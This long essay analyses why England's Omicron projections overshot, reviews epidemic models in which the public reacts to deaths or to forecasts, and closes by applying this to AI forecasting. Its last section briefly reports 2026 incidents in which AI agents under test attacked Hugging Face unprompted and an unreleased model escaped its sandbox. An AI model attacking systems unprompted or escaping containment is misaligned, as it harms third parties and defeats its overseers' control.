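| High | More effective | 318,000 | 47,100 | 4,500 |
| High | Less effective | 492,000 | 74,800 | 7,190 |

Daily hospital admissions in England had peaked at about 3,800 in January 2021, and three of the four scenarios exceeded that peak. Barnard and colleagues assumed that, apart from the effect of Plan B, mobility would stay near its late-November level.

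They also assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta in people with no immunity. Many of the people Omicron infected had some protection, so the average infection in the model was milder than with Delta. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) says that the risk of admission per infection was roughly halved in younger age groups and fell less in older ones. Critics still objected to the assumption of equal severity, and Nelson, in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, credited the bank JP Morgan with spotting it. In *Omicron scenarios* (2021), Barnard and colleagues acknowledged "substantial confusion" about the assumption and added a version in which Omicron had 70% of Delta's severity.

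SPI-M-O combined the LSHTM and Warwick results into ranges for ministers. The stricter options copied stages of the spring reopening. Under Step 2, shops were open but pubs could serve only outdoors. Under Step 1, non-essential shops were closed as well.

| Measures | Peak daily admissions | Peak daily deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 2 | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
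| Equivalent to Step 1 | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |

England stayed with Plan B, so the first row is the one to compare with what happened. At the hearing, the MP Aaron Bell put the peak at around 285 deaths a day, less than half the lowest figure in that row. Medley accepted that even the favourable end of the projections had been worse than reality.

Some comparisons made the projections look worse than they were. Bell also compared a peak of 212,000 cases with the projected 600,000 to 2 million infections a day, but case counts miss many infections because many infected people never take a test. The LSHTM death totals allow a fairer comparison. If deaths never exceeded 285 a day, the total over the five months was at most about 43,000, which rules out three of the four scenarios. The most optimistic scenario projected 24,700 deaths, an average of 164 a day, so it may have been fairly close.

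### Milder disease, boosters and caution

Milder disease was part of the explanation. In *Some reduction in hospitalisation for Omicron v Delta in England*, Imperial College London compared 56,000 Omicron cases with 269,000 Delta cases from the first half of December and found that people with Omicron were less likely to be treated in hospital. In a later statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, SPI-M-O noted that infections were rising among older people without the expected rise in admissions. It thought lower severity and effective vaccines together were highly likely to explain why care homes had fewer deaths than in earlier waves.

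However, the ranges given to ministers already allowed for much of this. SPI-M-O said that the Warwick results used for those ranges assumed 20% to 50% of the severity in Warwick's main case. Even at 20%, Warwick projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day without further measures.

Warwick's "severity" also combined the danger of the virus with the effectiveness of boosters. A value of 50% could mean that Omicron was half as dangerous as Delta, that boosters worked better than the main case assumed, or some mixture of the two. Warwick's main case gave boosted people 85% protection against severe disease, while LSHTM's most favourable case gave them 96.9%. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one reduces the share left unprotected from 15% to 3.1%, which could cut admissions among boosted people to about a fifth of the level in Warwick's main case without any change in the virus.

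How well boosters worked mattered much more than the government's decision on 12 December to speed up the programme. SPI-M-O said the extra doses would come too late to prevent admissions in 2021. In Barnard and colleagues' model, even a rollout at less than half the assumed speed did not substantially increase admissions or deaths, because the oldest people had already received their boosters before Omicron spread widely.

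Milder disease and stronger booster protection against severe illness could therefore account for a large gap in admissions and deaths. They can't easily explain why the wave also peaked earlier than projected, because they do little to slow the spread of infections. Medley also attributed the errors to a shorter generation time and a change in behaviour.

Barnard and colleagues estimated that Omicron infections were doubling every 2.4 days. They assumed a generation time of 5.5 days, which gave an Rt of 4.0. With a generation time of 3.5 days, the same growth would imply an Rt of about 2.5. The herd immunity threshold would then fall from 75% to 60% of the people still susceptible, and the wave would peak earlier and lower. The error grew as new data arrived, because when Omicron spread faster than the LSHTM team had expected, they raised their assumption about its transmissibility. By 6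 January, Keeling and Dyson (2022) were testing shorter generation times in *Warwick Omicron Modelling*.

Neither group tried to predict how people would react to the danger. SPI-M-O's list of assumptions says "None" for voluntary behaviour in both models. Medley told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that behaviour then changed on the scale of an earlier lockdown, with the first signs around 15 December. SPI-M-O had warned that caution prompted by rising admissions would come too late to lower the peak much, but people evidently became cautious without waiting for admissions to rise.

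The scenarios may have contributed to the change in behaviour. The government published SPI-M-O's ranges only on 18 December, after the change had begun, but LSHTM's results had been in the news the previous weekend. The news that weekend also covered South Africa and the government's announcements about Plan B and boosters, and no data separate people's responses to the scenarios from their responses to the other news. Not all the caution was voluntary, since the government had just asked people to work from home.

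A shorter generation time and greater caution both reduce infections, so the early peak can't show how much each contributed. Test data over Christmas were also unreliable, as SPI-M-O had expected. It seems safe to say only that boosters and lower severity reduced the harm per infection, while caution and the shorter generation time kept infections below the projections.

Leaving out voluntary caution also made new restrictions look more useful than they were. Barnard and colleagues projected that a return to Step 1 would prevent between 13,400 and 41,800 deaths, compared with a scenario in which the public took no further precautions, but some people had already stopped going to the pub. Report 9's reference case had the same problem, although this time the modellers said clearly that voluntary caution could make a big difference.

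### The dispute over which scenarios ministers saw

On 18 December Fraser Nelson, the editor of The Spectator, asked Medley on Twitter why the scenarios were so gloomy. Medley answered, "We generally model what we are asked to model," and added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision, as The Spectator reported. Nelson took this to mean that officials had commissioned bad outcomes and that modellers had left out equally plausible ones that wouldn't require a lockdown. The sociologist Robert Dingwall saw "a fundamental problem of scientific ethics".

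Medley and other members of the modelling group replied in the same magazine that the worst case gets the most attention but is only one of many futures they consider. At the hearing, Medley said that nobody told the modellers what to model, but that they discussed with officials which questions mattered, because there was no point in modelling a policy that no minister would consider. If the government cared about hospital admissions, for example, the models had to project them.

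Warwick tested severities down to 10% of its main case, so the modellers did not consider only frightening assumptions about the virus, and the strongest version of Nelson's charge is false. But no scenario in SPI-M-O's table for Plan B was as mild as what happened, and both groups had assumed no voluntary caution, which left out a plausible reason for a milder wave. In SPI-M-O's next set of results, Warwick added a scenario in which people voluntarily reduced their mixing by half as much as Step 2 restrictions would. SPI-M-O called this scenario "illustrative only", but it would have been useful a week earlier.

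Medley also described an incentive to be pessimistic. He told MPs that the worst thing for him would be for the government to ask why he had not warned that things could be so bad. This incentive makes sense for hospital planning, because preparing for too few patients does more harm than preparing for too many. But restrictions also do harm, so a minister deciding on them needs to know how likely the bad outcomes are.

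SPI-M-O deliberately did not say which scenario was most likely. Its chairs wrote that the outcomes could not be given prior probabilities, and Medley explained that the virus, the government's decisions and the public's reaction were all uncertain. He thought that if modellers named a most likely scenario, officials would look only at that one. He said modellers had tried this in September and got it wrong. Greg Clark, the committee's chairman, replied that ministers had to decide anyway and would have to rely on an uneducated guess if experts did not offer one.

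Clark's argument seems stronger. Each scenario already specifies the policy, so modellers could have given odds for outcomes under Plan B alone, even though future policy was uncertain. They could have used wide ranges to reflect how little they knew about severity and behaviour. SPI-M-O also attached probabilities to other claims. In its 15 December statement, it described 1,000 to 2,000 admissions a day in England by the end of the year as "highly likely", which it defined as 80% to 90%. Medley's practical objection is more convincing than the other two. Asking experts for careful probabilities takes time, and modellers had very little because infections were doubling every two days.

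The good outcome alone does not show that ministers were right to hold back. Medley pointed out that the same variant caused a severe wave of hospital admissions and deaths in the United States, and that what the modellers knew about it in early December was not good. Freedman argued in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* that the row exposed flaws in how the government used science. Medley conceded one of them at the hearing. His job was to inform the government, which published the scenarios, but nobody had the job of explaining them to the public.

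## Models that include the public's response

Neither group that projected England's Omicron wave included voluntary caution, and Report 9 had left it out of its reference case 21 months earlier. A modeller can include it by making transmission depend on the state of the epidemic, so that caution rises and falls during the simulation. This takes only one extra term in the equations, but estimating its size is much harder.

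### A simple response to deaths

Suppose that people and governments react to D, the number of deaths per million people per day:

Rt = R0 × S / (1 + kD)

S is the share of the population still susceptible, and k measures how strongly people respond to deaths. If R0 = 2.4, k = 0.35 and S is close to 1, then Rt is 2.4 while nobody is dying, and the epidemic grows. As deaths rise, Rt falls, reaching 1 when 1 + kD = 2.4, or D = 1.4/0.35 = 4. Above that level deaths fall, and below it they rise, so they settle at 4 per million per day. In a country the size of the United States, that is about 1,300 deaths a day, with nearly everybody still susceptible.

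The table shows how the settling level depends on the inputs. The starting case uses Report 9's fatality rate of 0.9%.

| Case | Daily deaths per million | Daily infections per million |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 440 |
| k halved | 8 | 890 |
| Fatality rate doubled | 4 | 220 |
| R0 raised to 3 | 5.7 | 630 |
| 20% of people immune | 2.6 | 290 |

If people tire of precautions and respond half as strongly, deaths settle at twice the level. If the virus is twice as deadly, deaths settle at the same level and infections halve, because half as many infections now cause enough deaths to make people cautious. In Report 9's reference case, which left out this feedback, doubling the fatality rate would have doubled the deaths. The fatality rate was the main source of doubt about the 510,000, but it doesn't affect where deaths settle once the feedback is included. The most important unknown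 is then k, the strength of the public's response, which can't be measured in a laboratory.

The cut in transmission at the settling point is 58% for any value of k. A more cautious population makes the same cut as a less cautious one, but at a lower death rate.

Epidemiologists knew before COVID-19 that people change their behaviour during epidemics. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* notes that total Ebola cases in West Africa in 2014 stayed well below the predictions of models that included containment measures but not the public's own changes in behaviour. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* cites an estimate that condom use averted 100 million HIV infections between 1990 and 2019.

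### Plateaus and waves

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, studied a more general version of this model, in which people's response divides transmission by 1 + (D/Dc)^n. Dc is the death rate at which people halve transmission, and n sets how abruptly they react around that rate. Deaths then settle near

Dc × (R0 − 1)^(1/n)

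With an R0 of 3 and a Dc of 50 deaths a day in a population of 10 million, this gives about 100 deaths a day for n = 1, 71 for n = 2 and 59 for n = 4. In the simulations, deaths rose quickly and then declined very slowly, while most people remained uninfected. Many American states had a similar plateau or slow decline in spring 2020, a shape that IHME's symmetric curve could not produce.

Deaths trail infections, so people who respond to deaths are responding to the epidemic as it was some weeks ago. When Weitz and colleagues lengthened the average hospital stay before death from 7 to 28 days in their model, the plateau turned into waves, and longer delays made the waves larger.

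The simpler model with k = 0.35 shows why. If each generation of infections lasts six days and deaths follow three generations later, infections keep multiplying while deaths are still low, and many more deaths are already on the way by the time people react. By a rough calculation, deaths peak at about 26 per million per day, more than six times the settling level. They then fall to about 0.1, people relax, and another wave follows about three months after the first. If deaths follow only one generation later, the waves soon die away. The calculation ignores immunity, and it exaggerates the swings because real people also react to case counts and news from hospitals.

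Weitz and colleagues checked their model against Google's data on people's movements in 17 states. If people responded only to current deaths, they would start moving around more once deaths began to fall. In most of the states, they started before deaths had peaked. The team could reproduce this by assuming that fatigue returned movement to normal as total deaths accumulated, and that lasting precautions such as masks made each contact less risky.

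They offered this version as a proof of concept, and a simpler explanation could also fit the data. Infections and hospital admissions start to fall before deaths do, so people following those numbers had a reason to relax early even if they weren't tired of precautions.

### Why reproduction numbers stayed near 1

The feedback pulls Rt towards 1 from both sides. In *A missing behavioural feedback in COVID-19 models*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) report that estimates of Rt up to May 2022 averaged 0.97 across all countries, and that the averages for 140 countries lay between 0.9 and 1.1. They find this surprising because countries differ so much, and they attribute it to people's response to risk.

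The averages can't show that behaviour kept Rt from staying far above 1, because immunity alone would have done the same over the long run. A little over two years contains about 140 generations of infection, and a steady Rt of 1.1 over that time would multiply infections more than 600,000-fold. No epidemic can grow that much without running out of people to infect.

Cumulative deaths per head varied more than a hundredfold between countries and had little correlation with mobility, healthcare capacity or government responses. Rahmandad and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in responsiveness, k. In the simple model, a country with ten times the k has a tenth of the deaths and makes the same 58% cut in transmission. They conclude that the trade-off between saving lives and protecting the economy was largely false, because every country had to bear the burden of keeping Rt near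 1, and the more responsive ones had fewer deaths for the same burden.

This does follow from the model over the long run. But a country moving from a high plateau to a low one has to hold Rt below 1 for a while, which requires extra precautions. Researchers also infer responsiveness from how each epidemic unfolded, so their estimates can reflect other differences between countries, such as how they recorded deaths.

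The feedback can also change who should be vaccinated first. Rahmandad and colleagues describe an American model in which adding the feedback changed the recommendation from vaccinating the elderly first to vaccinating people with many contacts first. Vaccinating the elderly mainly lowers the fatality rate, so in the simple model people relax until deaths return to 4. Vaccinating people with many contacts lowers transmission, and if it reduces R0 from 2.4 to 2, deaths settle at 2.9. The result depends on people continuing to respond to deaths in the same way after the vaccines arrive, which nobody could know in advance.

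### Forecasts with and without the feedback

A model can explain past waves and still fail to predict the next one. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad and colleagues looked for features shared by the more accurate models in the US Forecast Hub. They used 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths up to 20 weeks ahead, made by 61 models between April 2020 and March 2021.

In forecasts up to a few weeks ahead, ensembles and models that fitted curves or used machine learning beat ordinary SEIR-type models. Beyond four to five weeks, the ordinary SEIR-type models did better. The best group on average, at both short and long range, was SEIR-type models whose teams reset the numbers of exposed and infectious people to match recent data before each forecast.

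These are correlations, and teams that reset their models may have been more skilled. The comparison also grouped models by type, not by how they treated behaviour. The evidence about behaviour came from the documentation of the more accurate SEIR-type models, several of which made some assumption about how transmission would change. The team could confirm the whole loop in only one model on the Hub, IHME's, in which restrictions returned when daily deaths reached a threshold.

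Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a model of their own, SEIRb, where the b stands for behaviour. It keeps the four SEIR equations but lets the transmission rate β change:

β = β₀ × w / (1 + αf)^s

df/dt = (D − f) / τ

Here β₀ is the transmission rate when nobody perceives a risk, and w is the effect of the weather. Perceived risk, f, follows the death rate D with a delay of about τ. The delay has one value when perceived risk is rising and another when it is falling, since people may take up precautions faster than they drop them. α sets the strength of the response, and s sets its shape. With s = 1 and no weather effect or delay, the model reduces to the simple model.

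The team fitted SEIRb to each state's data on 46 dates, using only deaths and cases reported by then, and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. SEIRb had smaller errors than the median of all the models combined. When the team removed the public's response to deaths, SEIRb did worse than that median and most individual models. Resetting the model to recent data improved forecasts up to about eight weeks ahead, and the weather term helped more at longer range.

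This is the best evidence so far that including the feedback improves long forecasts, but it is retrospective. The team acknowledges that it designed SEIRb after seeing how the pandemic had gone. States also had waves at similar times, so a model that predicted the autumn peak would score well in many places at once. The data end before Delta and Omicron.

Removing the feedback also meant that only the weather could change the model's transmission rate. Teams in the Hub could re-estimate transmission every week without modelling why it changed. The researchers could not confirm that YYG-ParamSearch, one of the two best long-range entries, contained the feedback. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that a model needs some way to handle changing transmission, but is weaker evidence that it needs this feedback in particular.

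The feedback may explain why most teams' case forecasts on the Forecast Hub could not beat a flat line. If behaviour keeps pulling Rt back to 1, it is reasonable to guess that next month will be like this week, so a flat line has some of the advantage of a model that includes behaviour. SEIRb and the other best models beat a flat line at every horizon up to 20 weeks, although their advantage stopped growing after about 12 weeks.

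*Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* (Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah, 2023) reported a similar result with an even smaller model, which assumed that people adjust their contacts according to the number of cases and how fast it is changing. With only three fitted parameters, the model forecast cases in American states about as well as the CDC ensemble at one, three and four weeks, though the ensemble's case forecasts were poor. With the estimated responses, cases settled at a level above zero. To eliminate the virus, people would have had to respond to the total number of cases so far, which keeps growing even when current cases are low. Weitz and colleagues similarly found that deaths fell quickly after the peak, without a plateau, if people responded to total deaths.

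### Estimating the response before the first wave

Forecasters most needed to know k in March 2020, when the data contained almost no information about it. At 0.1 deaths per million per day, Rt is 2.32 if k is 0.35 and 2.36 if k is half that. Nobody could tell these two values of Rt apart in real data, yet daily deaths will settle at 4 per million with the higher k and 8 per million with the lower one.

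Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, measured how serious this problem is. They used SEIRb to generate 100 artificial epidemics with known parameters, then tried to recover those parameters from the first 60, 120 or 365 days of deaths. They could estimate the basic transmission rate well from 60 days of data. But their estimates of how strongly and quickly people responded were unreliable until the data covered a whole wave, even though they were fitting the same model that produced the data.

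They also forecast deaths for the following year with three approaches. The table compares the errors with those of the behavioural model fitted to 60 days of deaths.

| Data available | Behavioural model | Behavioural model with contact data | SEIR model without behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | reference | 8% lower | 11% lower |
| 120 days | 36% lower | 79% lower | 93% higher |
| 365 days | 82% lower | 82% lower | 36% lower |

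At 60 days the model without behaviour was slightly better because it had fewer parameters to get wrong, but by 120 days its error had more than doubled. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan warn that the early success could make modellers trust it for too long.

Data on people's contacts helped most at 120 days, when even small samples reduced the error considerably, but made very little difference at 60 days. Surveys like the one Jarvis and colleagues ran in March 2020 are therefore valuable, but they measure current behaviour, and a forecaster also needs to know what people will do when deaths are ten times higher.

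Forecasting a real epidemic is harder than forecasting the simulated one in this experiment. The simulated public responded the same way all year, and the researchers knew the correct equations and had perfect death counts. If people tire of responding, an estimate of k from the first wave may be wrong for the second. An estimate from Italy may also be wrong for Britain, because responses differ between regions far more than incubation periods do.

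### Two tests from 2026

In a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with built-in behaviour, 68% of studies fitted their models to data but only 25% compared forecasts with data, according to *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026).

Hong and colleagues compared a model that includes the public's response with a seasonal SEIR model in which nobody ever complies with social distancing. In the first model, people either comply or don't, and the share who comply grows when compliance has the better payoff. The payoffs depend on how many people are infected and how many others are complying. The team estimated the payoffs from 120 days of hospital data in each of four states, then forecast infections in the following months.

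| State | Change in median error over 60 days | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | −56% | −42% |
| California | −47% | −31% |
| Texas | −34% | −50% |
| Colorado | −5% | +6% |

In the first three states, the seasonal model predicted a rapid decline and missed the resurgence that followed. In Colorado, colder weather alone produced another wave in the model, so the behavioural term added nothing.

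The improvements are large, but the competing model was weak, and the team did not compare their model with forecasts from the Hub. They also chose a different date for the winter peak in transmission in each climate, from 20 December in Colorado to 20 February in Texas and Arizona. Their estimates of people's incentives were also unstable. In Texas, the pattern changed depending on whether they used 90, 120 or 150 days of data, so it is doubtful that the estimates measure anything Texans felt.

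Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, used a language model instead of an equation to represent the public's response. They started with diaries in which French people had recorded their contacts before the pandemic. Each week, the language model was given a diary, the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and selected which contacts the person would keep. The team converted the remaining contacts into rates of mixing between age groups and used these to run an epidemic model. The epidemic model's output was then fed into the language model for the next week.

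The team tried three language models on past data. In their simulations of the first French lockdown, average daily contacts fell from 12.67 to between 3.15 and 3.74, close to the 3.44 estimated from mobility data. The team then used one of the models, GPT-4o mini, to make 13 successive four-week forecasts of hospital admissions in autumn 2020. These had an average weighted interval score of 1,298 (lower is better), compared with 2,443 when the same epidemic model held contacts at the latest level estimated from mobility data. Simple statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. The best of them matched the GPT-4o mini forecasts one week ahead but did worse at longer horizons. The 95% intervals of the GPT-4o mini forecasts contained 96% of outcomes.

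The language model may have learned from its training data what the French did in autumn 2020. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and results changed little when they removed more clues or revealed the episode. They accept that the model may still have drawn on that training data despite these tests. The 13 forecasts also overlap and cover one wave in one country. The team had no contact survey from those months to check the generated contacts directly.

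The largest errors came in the weeks before the second French lockdown. The forecasts assumed that the rules would stay the same, so the language model had to predict only how people would behave under given rules, not what the government would do. IHME used a threshold to predict when governments would act, with little detail about the public. A forecast for several months ahead has to predict both, and a government's decision may be harder to predict than the average behaviour of millions of people.

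*Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology*, a 2026 editorial, still lists measuring behaviour over time and testing models on independent data among the field's central unsolved problems.

### When people respond to the forecast

None of these models includes a response to its own published output. Suppose that an epidemic will kill 100,000 people if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone publishes a forecast of F thousand deaths, people take precautions, and the number of deaths in thousands becomes

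100 / (1 + F/50)

| Published forecast (thousands) | Actual deaths (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 33 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 33 |
| 200 | 20 |

If a forecaster publishes 100, which would be correct if no forecast were published, the outcome will be 33. If the forecaster anticipates this and publishes 33, the outcome will be 60, because the lower number causes less alarm. The only forecast that comes true is 50, which is called a fixed point because the formula returns it unchanged.

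The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this problem ruled out economic forecasting, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954 by arguing that a forecaster can in principle find a price prediction that equals the outcome it causes. Herbert Simon answered him the same year with the same argument about elections.

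Simon's case concerned voters who join the side that is ahead or the one that is behind. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if no poll were published, but loses half a point for every point a published poll shows her above 50%. A published poll that shows her at 60% will reduce her share to 55%, while a published forecast of 56.7% will come true.

Such a number must exist if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. In the epidemic example, the outcome is above the forecast when F is 0 and below it when F is 100, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. To find that number, the forecaster has to know how strongly the public will respond. If people react half as strongly as the forecaster thinks, publishing 50 leads to an outcome of 67. The forecaster faces the same difficulty as with k, but may be able to observe people's response only once.

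If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the government imposes a lockdown whenever the forecast exceeds 50,000 deaths, and that 20,000 people die with a lockdown and 100,000 without one. A forecast above 50,000 then leads to 20,000 deaths, and any other forecast leads to 100,000, so no forecast is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a COVID-19 example of this kind in which even a probabilistic forecast can't be right.

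Their remedy is to publish both forecasts, 20,000 deaths with a lockdown and 100,000 without one. Whichever policy ministers choose, the forecast for it will still be correct. This formally justifies using scenarios, but only if publishing the forecasts affects deaths solely through the choice of policy. If publication also frightens people into staying at home under either policy, both numbers are too high. Report 9's policy projections could have been wrong for the same reason.

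Conditional forecasts are hard to score even when they state all their conditions. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules, which reward honesty when a forecast doesn't affect events, can reward incorrect conditional forecasts. Suppose deaths are easy to predict under a lockdown and hard to predict without one. A forecaster who wants a good score can exaggerate how many people would die without a lockdown. If ministers respond by imposing one, the forecaster is scored only on the easier prediction, and nobody can check the exaggerated number.

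### Learning from repeated forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know how the public will respond might try to learn this by publishing a forecast, observing the outcome and using that outcome as the next forecast. This works in the epidemic example, where the forecasts go from 100 to 33, 60, 45 and 52, approaching 50.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory of machine learning models whose predictions affect the data they later learn from. It calls a model stable if it best fits the data that result from using it, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data change little enough when the model changes, and if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge.

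This can happen when the public's response is steeper. If deaths are 100/(1 + (F/50)⁴), then 50 is still the only correct forecast. But if a forecaster starts at 55 and keeps publishing the last outcome, deaths will be about 41, then 70, 21 and 97. They will end up alternating between about 6 and 100, because people react strongly to each high forecast and barely react to each low one.

The theory also assumes that publishing the same forecast twice has the same effect each time. This assumption fails in an epidemic, because people gain immunity, get tired of taking precautions and remember how the last forecast turned out.

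A stable model need not be the most accurate one either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. With one choice of their parameters, if a forecaster predicts 75% heads, the coin lands heads 75% of the time. If the forecaster predicts 83%, it lands heads only about 77% of the time, but the average squared error is slightly smaller (0.183 compared with 0.188). The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the mismatch adds. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that search for a stable model end up at the model with the largest error.

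A prediction may pass every practical check and still be of little use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence events and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes. It then examines whether such predictions are valuable.

### Accuracy and lives

In the example where 50,000 deaths is the only correct forecast, higher forecasts are wrong but save lives. A forecast of 50,000 comes true. A forecast of 100,000 is three times too high because only 33,000 people die, and a forecast of 200,000 reduces deaths to 20,000. Yet a forecaster would be praised for the forecast of 50,000, while the higher ones would look like failures.

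Record and Pershing found the same conflict in their model, where overstated peaks led to lower actual peaks. Even their unadjusted forecast overstated the peak, because the simulated forecaster always assumed contacts would stay at their current level. They suggest treating accuracy as only one part of a forecast's performance, and ask whether a forecaster should exaggerate if that would save lives.

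The examples make exaggeration look better than it is, because the public in them believes every forecast. If people notice the exaggeration and start halving forecasts, a forecast of 100,000 deaths leads to 50,000 instead of 33,000, and an honest forecast of 50,000 leads to 67,000. The forecaster then has to keep exaggerating to have the effect that an honest forecast used to have. The precautions also have drawbacks that a count of deaths leaves out.

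A forecaster can alarm people honestly when alarm is justified. In the example, it is true that 100,000 people will die if nobody changes their behaviour, and saying so gives people the same reason to act as a false forecast would. This only works if readers notice the condition, and many readers of Report 9 did not.

### Did COVID-19 forecasts change behaviour?

In the example, publishing a forecast can cut deaths by two thirds, but nobody has measured an effect that large. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) opens with a disease forecast that looks wrong in hindsight because it led to drastic public health action. That can happen, but a forecast can also look wrong because people reacted to the disease itself, or because the forecaster made a mistake.

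The best evidence that projections had influence comes from cases where officials used them to choose a policy, such as twice-weekly testing at the University of Illinois and the 2022 booster recommendation in the United States. Those projections estimated what would happen under a given policy, so acting on them did not make them false.

There is much less evidence that forecasts changed the general public's behaviour. In March 2020 and December 2021, people heard alarming news about the virus at the same time as alarming projections, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The Forecast Hub's errors were also in the opposite direction from those that a strong public reaction to forecasts would cause.

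To separate the two loops, researchers would need to compare people who had the same news about the epidemic but saw different forecasts. A health department could randomly vary which projection visitors to its website see and then ask about their plans, although plans only roughly predict what people do. Without such data, a modeller has good reason to include a response to deaths, because the effects of that response are visible in every wave, but little basis for choosing the size of a response to the forecast.

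## What the epidemic case implies for forecasting AI

As in an epidemic, people may react to what AI systems do or to a forecast of what they will do. Either can lead developers to hold back a model, customers to buy more or less of it, or governments to restrict it. Boeken and colleagues used COVID-19 as an example in a general theory of predictions that affect their own outcomes, so that part of the comparison is published. The closer parallels between AI and COVID-19 below are inferences from the earlier cases, not claims by the people who made the AI forecasts.

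### How far different AI forecasts depend on people

People can change some of the things that AI forecasters predict much faster than others.

| Target | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and measured capability | A few developers, chip makers and power companies | Weeks for one training run, years for data centres |
| Spending and deployment | Investors, customers and developers | Weeks to months |
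| Regulation and harm | Governments, attackers, defenders and developers | Days after an incident, or not for years |

If the epidemic cases are a guide, forecasts should be most reliable for compute and capability and least reliable for regulation and harm. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, offers a partial test. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that real progress had been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, at least by the survey the forecasters had chosen. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which had not happened. Both outcomes depend heavily on how people react.

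But one of the more technical quantities was also far behind the scenario: uplift, meaning how much faster developers work with AI's help. A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected to an earlier overall score of 65% for this reason. The forecasters themselves estimated that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level, and benchmark scores and data centre construction had pulled the average up. In reply, the AI Futures side pointed out that AI companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

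The estimates changed again in November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this implies that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the reversal probably comes from better measurement, because the earlier estimates relied on surveys and judgement. Still, a target can be hard to forecast even when the public barely influences it.

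Forecasts of spending need more judgement about people. Lifland and colleagues found that a leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score that was rising by about 15 points a year. Extending both trends gives tenfold revenue growth every year. They expected Anthropic's revenue growth to slow soon, so they assumed five- to sevenfold growth instead.

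### What could play the part of the virus

In AI, the relation between training resources and the resulting capability is the best candidate for something that, like the length of infectiousness, doesn't depend on behaviour. In the AI Futures Project's model, ten times as much training compute always adds the same number of points to the capabilities index. If this is right, public alarm can't change that relation. But people decide how much compute to buy, which methods to use and whether to start the training run, so most of the inputs are more like people's contacts in an epidemic, which change with behaviour, than like the biology of the virus. The forecasters also doubt that a single number for compute can still determine capability.

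Another candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how its perplexity had improved over time and proposed using them to pace development. Perplexity is probably closer to the underlying process than a coding or mathematics test score. But once a legal or voluntary limit depends on it, developers have a reason to keep the reported number within the limit, so it too partly measures their behaviour.

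Both processes can also be self-reinforcing. Infections cause more infections, and AI systems increasingly help to build better AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly for this reason. He could observe this directly as chief executive of Anthropic. But an epidemic grows if everybody carries on as normal, while AI progress requires companies to keep buying chips, paying researchers and starting training runs. Forecasters therefore have no AI equivalent of the epidemic without any human response that Report 9 defined.

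*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI also depends on how carefully developers build and test their systems, and rejects the comparison to rolling "cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If so, AI harm has no equivalent of R0 that a forecaster could estimate first and then adjust for behaviour.

Some AI forecasts may nevertheless be easy, as four-week forecasts of deaths were, because the outcome is already on the way. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, relays a statement by Amodei that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Anyone who knew about the model in February could have predicted much of what the public would be able to use that summer. Epidemic forecasters could use case counts to anticipate deaths, but people outside the AI companies usually have no comparable data.

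### Responses to incidents and responses to forecasts in 2026

Most of the visible slowdowns in 2026 followed incidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic, which had less severe incidents of its own, announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks.

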